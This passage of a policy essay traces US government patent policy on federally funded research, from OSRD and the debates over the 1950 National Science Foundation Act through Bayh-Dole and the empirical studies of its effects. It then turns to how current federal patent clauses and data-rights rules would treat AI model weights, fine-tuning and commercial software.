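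In July 1945 Bush published his own plan for peacetime, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, which proposed a foundation run mainly by scientists. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, Bush thought a royalty-free patent licence "for governmental purposes" would normally protect the public. He did not want to require universities to patent their discoveries or to assign every right to the government. He saw little need for a detailed patent policy because the foundation would support basic research at universities, where he expected patents to be a minor by-product.

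This made the dispute easier to avoid but did not settle it. Kilgore also wanted the foundation to pay for applied research, and Bush agreed that patents mattered much more in applied research. Even so, Bush's proposed licence was wider than the one in OSRD's long form, because it covered all government purposes, not just defence.

### The War Department's objections

In September 1945, Patterson responded by letter to a draft executive order from the Justice Department, and Bush endorsed the letter for the Office of Scientific Research and Development. The order would have required government ownership in every development contract and made agencies apply to a new interdepartmental board for exceptions. Patterson replied that the government could not get good research by compulsion. His department usually had to choose from a very small group of companies, which were qualified because of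 what they had learned in competitive markets. During the war, these companies had been unwilling to sell inventions with commercial value.

Patterson's second objection was that many industrial scientists kept some commercial rights in their inventions, so their employers could not transfer those rights to the government. The department would then have to buy the rights from the scientists or use a less qualified contractor. Patterson gave no figures, and Kreeger found that research contractors almost always required their staff to assign their patents. The problem may have been serious at particular companies, but it seems a weak reason to reject government ownership everywhere.

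The third objection was that contractors would charge more if they had to give up title, but the evidence for this was mixed. Patterson also thought that Congress should decide such a large question after hearing from the people it affected, and Bush agreed.

### Two official studies

Roosevelt had created the National Patent Planning Commission at the end of 1941, after a federal inquiry drew attention to companies' abuse of patents. Bush urged Kilgore to wait for its findings. In its second report, which Congress printed in 1945, the commission recommended that the government not normally take full ownership of its contractors' inventions, except where public health or safety required it. The commission also wanted the government to be able to grant exclusive licences to the patents it owned, because "what is available for exploitation by everyone is undertaken by no one". On contractors'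 inventions, the commission's position was much closer to Bush's than to Kilgore's, although Issues in Science and Technology describes the commission's position as similar to Kilgore's.

Attorney General Tom Clark reached the opposite conclusion in May 1947 after a three-year investigation. His report, which Kreeger edited, recommended that every federal research contract reserve all rights in the resulting inventions to the government. An agency could make an exception only in an emergency, when it could not find a qualified organisation that would accept those terms. The contractor could then keep the commercial rights to inventions to which it had already made a substantial independent contribution.

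Even then, the contractor would have had to give the government a free licence and put the invention into adequate commercial use within a set period. If it missed that deadline, it would have had to license the invention to all applicants at a reasonable royalty. The government would have opened its own patents to everyone without charge, and a new patents administrator would have overseen the policy.

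The two studies differed most on who should own an invention when the agency had no special information about it. The commission would have left title with the contractor, while Clark would have given it to the government. Their exceptions overlapped a good deal. The commission's plan could have given the government title to a vaccine process, and Clark's could have let a company keep title to an improvement to its existing radio if nobody else could do the work in an emergency.

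The War Department thought Clark's exception was useless in practice. In January 1947, before the final report came out, Acting Secretary of War Kenneth Royall warned President Harry Truman that the plan would "wreck" the department's research programme. In his letter, which survives with the Office of Scientific Research and Development correspondence, Royall complained that the proposed administrator could block a military contract without any responsibility for defence. The Army and Navy supplied more than 95 per cent of the government's research-contract money, by the department's estimate, but each would have had only one seat on the new patent body, alongside eleven other agencies and four public groups.

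Royall also reported that companies had become extremely reluctant to take research contracts since the war ended, even under the existing licence policy. This supports the view that wartime cooperation was a poor guide to how companies would behave in peacetime. It also suggests that title was not their only concern, since the policy already let them keep it. Royall did promise to seek title where it was feasible and not too expensive, especially from universities and from organisations whose main business was research, which was roughly what OSRD had done.

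In 1950, Truman issued an executive order that set a general policy on government employees' inventions, but he did not impose Clark's rule on contractors.

### What Congress decided

Meanwhile, Congress had been trying to combine the two plans for a science foundation. Senator Warren Magnuson had introduced Bush's plan as S. 1285 in the same month that Kilgore introduced S. 1297. After joint hearings with about 100 witnesses, the two senators agreed in February 1946 on a compromise, S. 1850, whose text is in the Senate Committee on Military Affairs' *National Science Foundation* (1946). The bill's patent section would have applied to every federal agency and made inventions from federally financed research free to the public, with some exceptions.

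The head of an agency could have left a patent with a company only after finding that the agency had made "every reasonable effort" to get the work done without that concession. The company would also have had to contribute substantially through research at its own expense, and the government would have received a free, irrevocable licence for all governmental purposes. The conditions were stricter for a university or other non-profit body. The research had to be essential to defence or another field chosen by the President, and the institution had to license the patent to all applicants on uniform and reasonable terms.

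The bill also covered know-how and facilities. Contractors would have had to give the agency full data on their inventions and findings, which the foundation would have published unless the President withheld them for national security. Equipment bought with federal money would have remained government property, but the foundation could not have used it to run its own laboratories.

Under these terms Bell Labs might well have kept the patent on the summing amplifier, since it had paid for the early work on the gun director. But the Army would first have had to show that it had tried to find another arrangement. The foundation would then have reported the exception to Congress, with the reasons for it, the amount of public money involved and the rights the company had kept. OSRD's long form gave the company first claim to the patent, and no one had to justify this publicly.

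Kilgore's subcommittee thought everyone could accept the principle that the results of research "fully financed" by the government should be available to all. According to the Senate Committee on Military Affairs, no witness had disagreed with it. But much of the dispute was over work that the government had not fully financed, and witnesses could support public access without agreeing that the government should take title.

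Patterson, by then Secretary of War, warned that the "every reasonable effort" test might force the Army to choose a more expensive and less suitable contractor only because it demanded fewer rights. The rules for non-profit bodies might exclude MIT, which had a policy of keeping its patents. He asked for a complete exemption for the armed services, provided they obtained at least a free licence for governmental purposes. The Navy added that if American inventions became public property, the government would have nothing to trade for other countries' technology.

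A minority of the committee went further and listed the "elimination of the private patent system" among its objections. This was an exaggeration, because the bill did not cover privately financed inventions. But it would have changed the terms of existing federal contracts after 120 days, and Patterson expected many contractors to refuse or demand payment.

The Senate passed S. 1850 in July 1946, but the House did not act on it. A rival House bill, H.R. 6448, would have let the foundation leave patents with its contractors. Wallace, by then Secretary of Commerce, objected that this would approve the practices that had favoured large companies during the war. Arguments over who should control the foundation took up most of the next four years. Truman vetoed a bill in 1947 because it gave the President too little authority over the foundation.

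The National Science Foundation Act of 1950 gave Bush most of what he wanted on the control and funding of science, but it adopted neither side's rule on patents. It required the foundation's research contracts to deal with inventions "in a manner calculated to protect the public interest" while respecting the contractor's fair claims. It did not specify whether the public interest required the government to take title or only a licence.

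The patent section also applied only to the foundation's own contracts. By 1950 other agencies had taken over most of OSRD's work and controlled far more research money than the foundation would. Each agency could decide who would own the inventions it paid for, except where Congress had passed a special law, as it had for atomic energy. Some agencies took title and others let the contractor keep it.

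## Did it matter who held title? What the later record shows

For thirty years after 1950, some federal agencies owned the inventions they paid for and others took only a licence. Comparing the two should have helped to settle the argument between Bush and Kilgore, but people on both sides tended to treat three separate questions as one. The first is whether OSRD's research had lasting effects, which it may have had whoever held the patents. The second is whether leaving title with contractors helped to cause any such effects. The third is whether the gains went to a few large companies or spread much more widely, either of which could have happened under either rule.

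### Patents and jobs after the war

Gross and Sampat (2020), in *Inventing the Endless Frontier*, matched 2,254 OSRD contracts, held by 461 contractors, to the resulting patents. For each field of technology, they calculated the share of American patent applications filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD research, then checked whether fields with a high share grew faster after the war.

Some of the fields OSRD funded might have been growing in every country, so British and French patenting serves as the comparison. In the quarter of fields where OSRD had been most active, American patenting after the war was nearly 40 per cent higher than in Britain and 60 per cent higher than in France, relative to pre-war levels and to fields OSRD had not touched. In the fields where it had been least active, the difference was close to zero. War damage to the British and French economies as a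 whole can't explain this pattern, because it would have held back the other fields too. Leaving out weapons made little difference to the results.

Gross and Sampat also compared US counties. Before the war, patenting in a field had not been growing faster in counties where OSRD would account for more of that field's patents. Patenting in these counties jumped during the war, fell back when it ended, and then climbed for decades. By 1970, a county with twice the OSRD share was producing about 30 per cent more patents in the field. The gain per resident was only about 10 per cent, so population growth accounted for much of the increase. Nearly all of the increase occurred in counties that were already among the most inventive in the 1930s.

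Gross and Sampat also find an effect on employment. By their reading, counties with twice as many wartime OSRD patents in electronics had 60 to 65 per cent more jobs in communications and electronics manufacturing in 1970 and 1980. This is a little too high. Their formula uses logarithms, so a coefficient of 0.6 means that doubling the patents multiplies employment by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, which is an increase of about 50 per cent. The 30 per cent figure for patents seems to be overstated in the same way and would fall to about 23 per cent. The employment estimate also depends on only 122 observations across three years.

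OSRD did not choose its contractors at random, and Cold War military spending later went to many of the same places. The similar growth rates before the war make it less likely that OSRD simply chose places that would have grown faster anyway, but the study can't fully separate the effects of wartime funding from those of the later spending. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-started*, reached the same broad conclusion and found effects that lasted until at least the 1970s.

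### Why this does not settle the patent question

The archives record the patent clause for 89 per cent of the contracts, so a researcher could compare the inventions made under each type of clause. The 2020 study did not do this, and the result would be hard to interpret because companies usually had the long form, while the big university laboratories had the short form. Comparing the clauses would therefore largely mean comparing companies with universities, and work in the companies' ordinary lines of business with work on radar and rockets.

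The study rules out the strong claim that lasting growth depended on contractors owning the patents. OSRD spent about two-thirds of its money under the short-form clause. The county around MIT and Harvard is the study's clearest example of a post-war boom, and much of its wartime jump in patents came from radar research, which the government controlled under that clause. This doesn't prove that government control caused the boom.

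Gross and Sampat also found no evidence that the long-run growth came from later patents by OSRD's own contractors and inventors, or from later patents that directly cited OSRD's. This suggests that patents were not the main channel. They tentatively attribute the growth to local universities, laboratories and skills that the war built up and other inventors then used. If exclusive ownership had driven the growth, the owners should have been the ones building on their inventions. Ownership could still have affected who sold the resulting products and at what price, which patent counts don't measure.

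### Defence licences and atomic title

The Department of Defense followed a licence policy much like OSRD's long form. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over the bomb project's work, followed a title policy, as did the agriculture, interior and health departments. NASA began with a title policy in 1958 and moved mostly to licences in 1963. Congress ended the split with the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which let universities and small businesses keep title. President Ronald Reagan extended this to large companies in 1983.

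The Department of Defense and the AEC both produced more patents per research dollar in the 1950s and 1960s than NASA or the Department of Agriculture, according to Gross and Sampat, so neither policy had an obvious advantage on that measure. But patent counts don't measure whether anyone turned the inventions into products, which was the concern in Bush's argument.

The most thorough attempt to find out whether it mattered who held title was Harbridge House's *Government Patent Policy Study* (1968), which a federal committee commissioned. The firm sent questionnaires about every government-sponsored invention patented in 1957 and 1962, covering a longer period for agencies with few patents, and got answers on about 60 per cent of them. It also surveyed companies that had taken licences to government-owned inventions.

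| | Contractors' inventions | Government-owned inventions licensed to other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number with information | 2,024 | 126 |
| Number in commercial use | 251 (12 per cent) | 10 (8 per cent) |
| Sales up to the end of 1966 | $406 million, by contractors that owned the invention | $210 million, by holders of non-exclusive licences |
| Where the largest sales arose | Transistors, vacuum tubes, machine controls, computers and gas turbines | Potato flakes |

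The two groups aren't comparable, although contractor-owned inventions seem to have a higher rate of use. Each of the 126 government-owned inventions had already drawn a licence request, which should have raised their rate of use, but the count left out any use by the contractor that had made the invention. Government-owned inventions had higher average sales, at about $21 million for each one in use, against roughly $2 million for each invention that a contractor owned and used. A few successes dominate both averages, and three patents on potato flakes account for about half of the licensees' sales.

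Other surveys from the period found similar rates. Watson and Holman (1966), in *Evaluation of NASA's Patent Policies*, took 10 per cent as the typical rate of commercial use for all patented inventions from government-financed research. Holman's 1963 survey of inventors had found a rate of 10 to 15 per cent for government-owned patents alone, a range that includes the 12 per cent Harbridge House found for contractors' inventions. These figures make it hard to argue that one policy got many more inventions into use than the other.

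The agencies' purposes mattered more than who held title. The Department of Defense paid for inventions that met military needs, and civilian use was mostly a coincidence. Limited commercial potential accounted for more than 70 per cent of the main reasons companies gave Harbridge House for not using an invention. The Department of Agriculture, by contrast, tried to develop products that people would buy. It arranged pilot production of potato flakes, tested them in supermarkets and gave the results to the food industry.

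This difference also gives some support to Bush's argument about risky first investments. Companies that commercialised defence inventions spent 57 per cent of their own money on further technical development, whereas users of the civilian agencies' inventions spent only 21 per cent on it, because the government had already done most of that work. Harbridge House concluded that contractor title encouraged use when an invention still needed expensive adaptation and the contractor knew the market. Government title worked well when the agency finished the development and promoted the result. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government corporation, did this with its fertilisers, which many small regional producers then made. Kreeger had proposed much the same remedy, with the government paying for pilot plants.

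Companies had a chance to provide better evidence for exclusive rights in 1965, when a Senate subcommittee asked several industry associations for examples of government-financed inventions that companies had developed because they owned the patents. Watson and Holman report that by the following year only about two dozen companies had responded, half of them anonymously. None had said how much it had earned, and most could not identify what they had spent on developing a particular invention. Poor record-keeping may explain some of this, but the responses gave little support to industry's claim to Congress that title was essential.

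### Would contractors accept government title?

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, thought the threat to refuse contracts was mostly a bluff. He held posts in both the AEC and the Navy when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in June 1961 (U.S. Senate, *National Patent Policy*, 1961). In *Government Patent Policy*, a statement from 1977 or later, he argued that the AEC had taken title for more than 25 years with little trouble finding contractors. He had no trouble finding them for naval reactors either, although they knew they would not receive patent rights.

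In Rickover's experience, the people who ran these companies cared mainly about profits and the know-how they gained from the work. He also accused the companies of telling their employees and subcontractors that whoever paid for an invention should own it, while telling the government that the inventor should. He conceded that a few inventions might go unused unless the contractor had exclusive rights.

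Contractors disputed that the work was profitable enough without patents. In evidence to the U.S. Senate (1961), their side described government research as "low profit work" and singled out the AEC for refusing to reimburse ordinary expenses such as bidding costs and head-office overheads. They said a contractor was fortunate if its fixed fee covered the costs the agency had disallowed. If they were right, a patent was part of the pay, and an agency that took title should have expected to pay more in some other way. But this argument is about price and doesn't contradict Rickover's claim that companies signed the contracts.

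Rickover's evidence has a different weakness, because he dealt with the companies that had accepted his terms, in a field where the government was by far the most important customer. A firm with a large civilian market had more to lose from accepting such terms. Harbridge House found that companies working mainly for the government, and makers of complex systems such as aircraft, were unlikely to turn down research because of patents. Electronics companies and small firms trying to build a product line were choosier.

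Several companies hesitated over or refused contracts from the Department of the Interior, whose programmes included removing salt from seawater. In some of these programmes the department wanted rights in the contractor's existing patents as well as title to new inventions, and no other demand provoked such a strong reaction. Patent terms also reduced industry's voluntary help with a government programme in medicinal chemistry. Harbridge House had too little information to say how common such refusals were, but it found that the chance to gain technical skills was usually enough to persuade companies to take part, unless they had already invested heavily in the field.

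### What it costs to lock an invention away

An agency with title could open an invention to everyone or keep it from everyone, and during the war the government mostly kept its atomic patents closed. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the wartime programme that made this possible. From July 1940, the Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an application secret and could withhold the patent for as long as necessary. The inventor could offer the invention to the government and later seek compensation for its use, but anyone who disclosed it risked losing the patent and, from 1941, going to prison for up to two years.

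The office had issued 11,182 of these orders by June 1945, covering about one in 25 patent applications filed during the war. It lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945, and by the end of the year fewer than 800 remained, most of them on nuclear inventions. The release is useful for research because it put thousands of ordinary companies back under normal rules at the same time.

Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives and linked them to a file of nearly 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979. He left out the atomic bomb project, whose patents had stayed secret. Companies that had received many secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Some stopped patenting altogether for a time. The effect was strongest among companies outside the war research programme, which often had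 no government customer for the invention. It was weaker among large companies.

Secrecy also affected other inventors. Later patents were less likely to cite inventions that had been secret for a long time, which Gross attributes to follow-on inventions never being made. In a case study of Du Pont, he found signs that the company could not bring its secret inventions to market until the secrecy orders ended. But the policy did keep inventions secret, as the government wanted. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or publications until after the war.

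These harms were probably greater than those of government title alone. A secrecy order stopped the company from getting a patent, publishing the invention or selling it openly, whereas a contractor that lost title could often still use the invention under a licence. The orders also applied to militarily sensitive fields, where demand changed when the war ended, so secrecy may not explain the whole shift. The study is better evidence about the atomic contracts, where the government combined title with secrecy, than about the radar patents.

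### Who gained?

Kilgore was right that OSRD concentrated its money. By Gross and Sampat's count, MIT received $106.8 million, or 23 per cent of the total, and Caltech another 17 per cent. The ten largest university contractors received over 61 per cent. The ten largest corporate contractors received 12.5 per cent, led by AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, with $15.2 million. More than 90 per cent of the money went to ten states.

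However, most of this concentration was in universities, where OSRD usually kept control of the patents, so it gives little support to Kilgore's worry about companies' market power.

The evidence better supports his worry about regions. Gross and Sampat call his concern about lasting concentration prescient, because post-war growth widened the lead of places that were already ahead. Within those places, though, patenting grew among newcomers as well as established firms, and among individuals as well as companies, so a region's lead did not have to mean that one company controlled its industry.

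Harbridge House looked for market power directly and found little. Fifty firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the inventions in its sample and of their commercial use. But only 55 contractor-owned inventions, or 2.7 per cent of the sample, played a critical role in a commercial product. Five companies accounted for all the refusals to license, which involved 15 inventions. These findings are more reassuring about individual patents than about a company that collects hundreds of them over many years, because the survey covered only a few years' patents and did not measure their combined effect.

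The contracts probably gave companies a larger advantage than the patents did. In the 1960s, twenty companies did two-thirds of industry's research for the federal government. Watson and Holman wrote, "What procurement does, patent policy can hardly undo." Western Electric and General Electric were among OSRD's largest industrial contractors, and both were still leading defence research contractors 25 years later.

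Pfizer is an example of what a company could gain from the work alone. Before the war it was a chemical manufacturer that knew how to make citric acid by fermentation. The government brought it into the effort to mass-produce penicillin. According to Gross and Sampat, Pfizer filed an average of 3.4 patents a year between 1930 and 1945 and 42.8 a year in the 1950s, by which time it had become a drug company. The Smaller War Plants Corporation had predicted that firsthand knowledge would give companies this kind of lead.

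### Vaccine contracts in 2020

Pfizer was also central to the closest recent parallel, Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. Most of the programme's money came through the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a small federal agency whose COVID-19 contracts had reached $26.5 billion by the spring of 2021. BARDA paid for trials and factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work, and agreed in advance to buy doses at set prices.

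The intellectual property terms varied. Pfizer took a purchase agreement but no research money, and the health department said the government was therefore "not entitled to any rights" in the company's intellectual property. OSRD got more from its unpaid contracts for synthetic penicillin, which arranged for patent licences.

Public money helped fund the research behind Moderna's vaccine, and campaigners argued that the government should use any patent rights it had to widen access. State attorneys general wanted the government to use the "march-in" power in the Bayh-Dole Act to force wider licensing of remdesivir, an antiviral drug it had arguably helped to develop. That power lets an agency require further licences to an invention it has funded, but no agency had ever used it. Rickover had dismissed an earlier version as cosmetic, because the government had reserved march-in rights since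 1963 and had not used them by the end of 1975.

Relaxing COVID-19 vaccine patents had little visible effect by itself. Moderna and AstraZeneca both promised not to enforce theirs during the pandemic, but by June 2021 Gross and Sampat had not seen many other manufacturers enter the market. They suggest that patents may not have been the main obstacle, or that the promises may have been too short to make entry worthwhile. Making a vaccine also takes costly know-how, and a promise not to sue does not transfer it.

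When Gross and Sampat compared the two emergencies, they found a good case for leaving title with companies. Cash could answer many of a contractor's objections, but ownership also gives the contractor a reason to assign its best people to the government's problem. However, patents can slow production and keep prices high when a solution needs to spread quickly. OSRD had one main customer, the military, and its licence let the military order from any supplier. A vaccine had to reach the whole population, so terms on price and access mattered more. Gross and Sampat do not propose a general rule, and they say the right balance is hard to find without more evidence.

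Warp Speed provides little of that evidence. Its vaccines arrived unusually fast, but the companies had guaranteed sales as well as patents, and no comparable programme offered the same money but gave the government title.

The evidence that OSRD's research had lasting effects is fairly strong, although later military spending probably accounts for some of them. The evidence that contractor title caused those effects is weak. Title seems to have mattered for particular companies and for inventions that needed a lot of further work, but nobody has shown that it changed the overall result. There are good records of which institutions got the money and which places grew, but poor records of prices and profits. In 2024, Gross and Sampat wrote that nobody had yet systematically evaluated the effects of patent policy across the whole government.

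## What rights do present federal rules give the government in AI models?

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities and small firms keep title to federally funded inventions by default, without that evidence, partly to replace a patchwork of agency policies. Presidents had issued guidance in 1963 and 1971, but it was so flexible that by 1979 agencies were using about 20 different patent arrangements, according to *Patent And Trademark Amendments Of 1980 Set The Stage For Uniform Patent Practice* (1982), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

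The Bayh-Dole Act does not cover large firms. They keep title to their inventions under Reagan's memorandum of 1983 and an executive order of 1987. Subpart 27.3 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the general rulebook for government purchasing, puts both into effect. A large AI developer's right to keep its patents therefore rests mainly on presidential policy, which a later president could change more easily than a statute.

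As an exception, an agency can still claim title in "exceptional circumstances", to protect intelligence work, or at certain nuclear facilities. A Senate committee's example of exceptional circumstances was a product that an agency planned to fund and promote until it was in commercial use, which is roughly what the Department of Agriculture had done with potato flakes. By February 1982 only the Energy Department had reported using the exception, in a dozen agreements. Since 1980 agencies have had to justify taking a patent, whereas Kilgore's compromise bill of 1946 would have made them justify leaving one with a company.

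### The present patent clause

*952.227-11 Patent rights* (1995), the Energy Department's version for small firms and non-profit bodies, gives the contractor two months to tell the agency about an invention after the inventor reports it in writing to the contractor's patent staff. The contractor then has two years to decide whether to keep title, and another year to file for a patent. If it misses a deadline, the agency can demand title. The contractor normally still keeps a free licence, unless it failed to report the invention on time.

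The Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has a separate clause for large companies. Its current rules, in *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* (2026), title that clause "Ownership by the Contractor", so the contractor again starts as the owner.

| Term | OSRD's long form | Present standard clause |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Contractor, for inventions on which it files | Contractor, if it reports, claims title and files on time |
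| Inventions covered | Those first reduced to practice under the contract, by building them or by filing | Those conceived or first actually built under the contract |
| Deadline for reporting | Final settlement of the contract | Two months after the inventor's written report |
| If the contractor declines title | Government may file, and contractor keeps a licence | Government may take title, and contractor normally keeps a licence |
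| Price and length of the government's licence | Free and irrevocable | Free and irrevocable |
| Purpose of the licence | Military, naval and national defence | Any use by or for the United States |
| Contractor's existing patents | Option to buy a defence licence | No rights |
| Licences for other firms' own business | No power to require them | March-in rights |

The present licence covers every government purpose, a scope that NDRC asked for in 1940 and failed to get. It also covers an idea that an engineer has during the contract and builds later at the company's expense. But filing for a patent no longer counts as making the invention. Under the present rules, the May 1941 application for Swartzel's summing amplifier would be irrelevant, and the Army's free licence would depend on whether anyone had built the circuit before the contract began.

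The main addition is march-in rights, which let an agency grant a licence to a federally funded invention itself if the owner refuses to license another firm on reasonable terms. The agency can do so only if the owner is not taking effective steps to bring the invention into use, health or safety needs remain unmet, the owner is not meeting a federal requirement for public use, or someone has broken the rules on manufacturing in the United States. These grounds don't mention price, but the regulation defines bringing an invention into use as making its benefits available to the public "on reasonable terms", so an excessive price arguably meets the first ground.

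Agencies put a patent clause in contracts for experimental, developmental or research work, so none of this applies to an ordinary purchase. If a company trains a model with its own money and then sells the government a subscription, the government gets no patent licence.

### What patents, copyright and trade secrets protect

Even where the clause applies, patents cover little of a frontier model. Patent law excludes abstract ideas, including mathematics, and the Supreme Court held in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) that running such an idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. In April 2025 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* that a company cannot get a patent just for using generic machine learning on a new kind of data. Improvements in training may still qualify. Later that year, in *Ex parte Desjardins*, a Patent Office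 appeals panel accepted that a way of teaching a model new tasks while preserving what it had learned was eligible for a patent.

Developers also have practical reasons to avoid patents. An application normally becomes public after eighteen months, so a company that patents a training method tells its rivals how the method works. The company may then struggle to prove that a rival is using the method, because training happens in private.

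Weights are a poor fit for patent law because they are a list of numbers, although a patent on a model's design could cover a machine that runs them. Copyright is also doubtful, because a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a copyrighted work needs a human author. An automatic process sets the weights, but people design the model, select the data and decide when to stop training. It is unsettled whether those choices make the weights a human work. SOF AT&L's *Intellectual Property from the Government Perspective* (2026), a set of slides from the acquisition lawyers for US special operations forces, lists AI among the technologies for which the nature of the intellectual property is an open question. Trade secret law offers much firmer protection for weights than patent or copyright law.

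Copyright protects **training code** that people write, but a competitor can write different code that does the same thing. Code that an AI system writes without enough human contribution may have no copyright, under the position the US Copyright Office took in January 2025. Trade secret law can protect both kinds of code if the company doesn't publish them.

**Training data** often belongs partly to other people. A developer may own copyright in its original selection or arrangement of material without owning the material itself, and it can keep its cleaned and labelled collection secret. The Copyright Office suggested in May 2025 that weights could count as copies of works a model has memorised. If so, delivering weights to the Defense Department could breach its rules, which forbid a contractor to deliver someone else's copyrighted material without obtaining a suitable licence for the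 government.

**Training methods** fall outside copyright, which protects only the way someone expresses a method. Patents may cover a few, and the rest depend on secrecy. IPWatchdog's *Seizing the Secret Sauce*, an opinion article from July 2026, describes a similar problem with the prompts and workflows that contractors write to make a model useful. It says they are unlikely to be patentable and are generally outside copyright, and warns that a model's logs can record a contractor's know-how step by step. A customer that receives the logs may have most of what it needs to replace the contractor.

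**Fine-tuned models** raise these same uncertainties and also a question of ownership. A model fine-tuned on an air force's maintenance records may contain secrets belonging to both the air force and the AI company. The air force would not want the company to sell the model to an airline, and the company would not want a competitor to get it from the air force. Intellectual property law does little to resolve this, so the parties have to settle it in the contract.

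### How data rights follow the money

The federal rules on data rights are therefore more important for AI. They cover the government's rights to use, copy and disclose technical data and software. Under the Defense Department's rules, the contractor keeps ownership and the government gets an irrevocable licence, whose scope generally depends on who paid for development.

| Category | Who paid for development | What the government may do itself | What it may let others do |
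|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | Government alone | Anything | Anything, including commercial use |
| Government purpose rights | Both | Anything | Government work only, normally for five years, after which the rights become unlimited |
| Restricted rights (software) | Contractor alone | Run it on one computer at a time, keep backups and modify it | Certain repairs, service work and urgent tactical changes |
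| Limited rights (technical data) | Contractor alone | Use it internally, but not for manufacture | Emergency repairs and a few other uses |

Government purpose rights are much stronger than they sound because of their five-year limit. A company that shares the cost of developing software with the government has the commercial market to itself for five years from the signing of the contract, unless it negotiates a different period. After that, the government may let anyone sell the software. OSRD's long form, by contrast, never let the government license an invention for ordinary commercial use. Five-year-old weights might have little commercial value, but the training methods behind them could still be useful. Small firms in the government's special research programmes get much better terms, because the government has only restricted rights in their software for twenty years.

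The accounting rules can help or hurt a developer. Private expense includes costs that a company charges to its general overhead, even if government contracts later repay part of that overhead. But under a fixed-price contract, anything the company spends above the contract price doesn't count as private expense. For example, if it agrees to develop a model for $10 million and has to spend $30 million to finish it, the extra $20 million doesn't count.

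The date of development also matters. Software counts as developed once someone has run it successfully and tested it enough for an expert to expect it to work as intended. A base model, the general-purpose model from which a company makes more specialised ones, would easily meet this standard if it was already on sale when the contract began.

Contracting officers may not require a company to give up its rights in privately developed software to win a contract. They can consider the company's restrictions on government use when they compare bids, and they can negotiate for more rights. The company has to list its restrictions before the award and mark the software on delivery. Officials may assume that unmarked software is free to release, and the company normally has six months to ask to correct the mistake. Failing to mark secret model weights could hurt a company far more than losing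 title to a patent.

### Can anyone separate the government's part?

The Defense Department tells officials to trace funding to the "lowest practicable segregable portion" of software, such as a subroutine that performs one function. If a company adds a government-funded map display to its own navigation program, the government can have unlimited rights in the display and restricted rights in the rest of the program. This deals well with the companies' 1940 complaint about small adaptations.

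Dividing rights by who paid for each part works less well for a neural network. Suppose a developer has spent $1 billion on a base model and the Air Force pays $5 million to fine-tune it. If the developer stores the changes in a separate file, that file is the government's part, which it can share freely, and the base model remains the company's.

If the government pays $5 million for fine-tuning that directly changes the original weights of a model that cost $1 billion, it could argue that both sides paid for the result and claim government purpose rights in the whole model. It could then give the model to a rival contractor for military work, and after five years it could release the model commercially.

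The developer has a good technical reply. The new weights are the old weights plus a change:

W_new = W_base + ΔW

A company that has kept both versions can subtract one from the other to find the exact change, ΔW. It can then say that W_base was complete before the contract and that the government paid only for ΔW. But it is not obvious that ΔW is legally a "segregable portion" of the software. A subroutine does something recognisable by itself, while ΔW is a huge table of small adjustments that means nothing without W_base.

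Practising lawyers are cautious. Evans and Conroy (2024), in *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights*, warn that tracing the funding of a retrained network may be extremely difficult, and that contractors generally have the burden of proving private expense. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026), written by a law firm that advises contractors, describes two risks for which it finds no clear regulatory answer. Using one base model for commercial and government work could create an argument about mixed funding, and the government might claim that fine-tuned weights were developed under its contract even when the base model was entirely commercial. Both articles advise companies, so they concentrate on the risks to them.

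Civilian agencies follow different rules, which do not expressly divide software into its smallest separable parts. Evans and Conroy think a civilian agency could arguably claim unlimited rights in a delivered model after even a slight update to its parameters during the contract. Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) reports that the General Services Administration has drafted a separate clause for AI.

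### The exception for commercial software

A developer can avoid most of this argument if its model qualifies as commercial software. The Defense Department's definition covers software that people use for non-government purposes and that the company has sold, leased or licensed to the public, or offered to. A minor modification for the government does not change the software's commercial status. A modification is minor if it leaves the software's ordinary function largely intact or is a type that companies customarily provide in the commercial market.

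For commercial software, the department normally accepts the licence that the company offers other customers, and no standard data-rights clause applies. Government funding then doesn't automatically give the government more rights. If developers routinely fine-tune models for banks and hospitals, the Air Force's $5 million might pay for the fine-tuning without buying any special rights in the result. The department can negotiate for more rights, but it cannot force the company to transfer them.

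A model that the developer trained especially for military planning and never offered to anyone else would be harder to describe as commercial. The status of models that customers can use only over the internet is also somewhat uncertain. Evans and Conroy note that the civilian definition expressly includes software offered as a service, while the Defense Department's refers to software that a company sells, leases or licenses. A developer would presumably answer that its terms of service are a licence, which seems reasonable for the service as a whole but less certain for weights that no customer has received.

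### Are weights software, technical data or a database?

These rules all assume that a file of weights can be classified. The Defense Department defines software as programs, source code, algorithms, processes, formulae and related material that would let someone reproduce or recreate the software. Technical data is recorded scientific or technical information, excluding software. A database is a collection of data in a form that a computer can process, and is also separate from software.

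Weights most literally fit the definition of a database, since they are a collection of numbers that a computer processes, but their function better fits the definition of software. Without the weights, the code that runs the model produces nonsense, and the weights let another person recreate the model. Evans and Conroy treat changes to a neural network's parameters as changes to its code. According to National Law Review, however, the existing categories are hard to apply to weights and sometimes do not apply at all.

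The department's own guidance uses another label for weights. An August 2025 supplement, quoted in Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026), puts them under "Model Data" and says they determine the ability to retrain a model and modify its behaviour. The label is useful for planning a purchase, but it is not a category in the regulation, so it doesn't settle which licence applies.

For a model that the government paid for in full or in part, the choice between software and non-commercial technical data makes little difference, because both lead to unlimited or government purpose rights. It matters a great deal for a model that a company developed with its own money:

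| If weights are | Default rights in a commercial model | Default rights in a non-commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Whatever the company's usual licence allows | Restricted rights, on one computer at a time |
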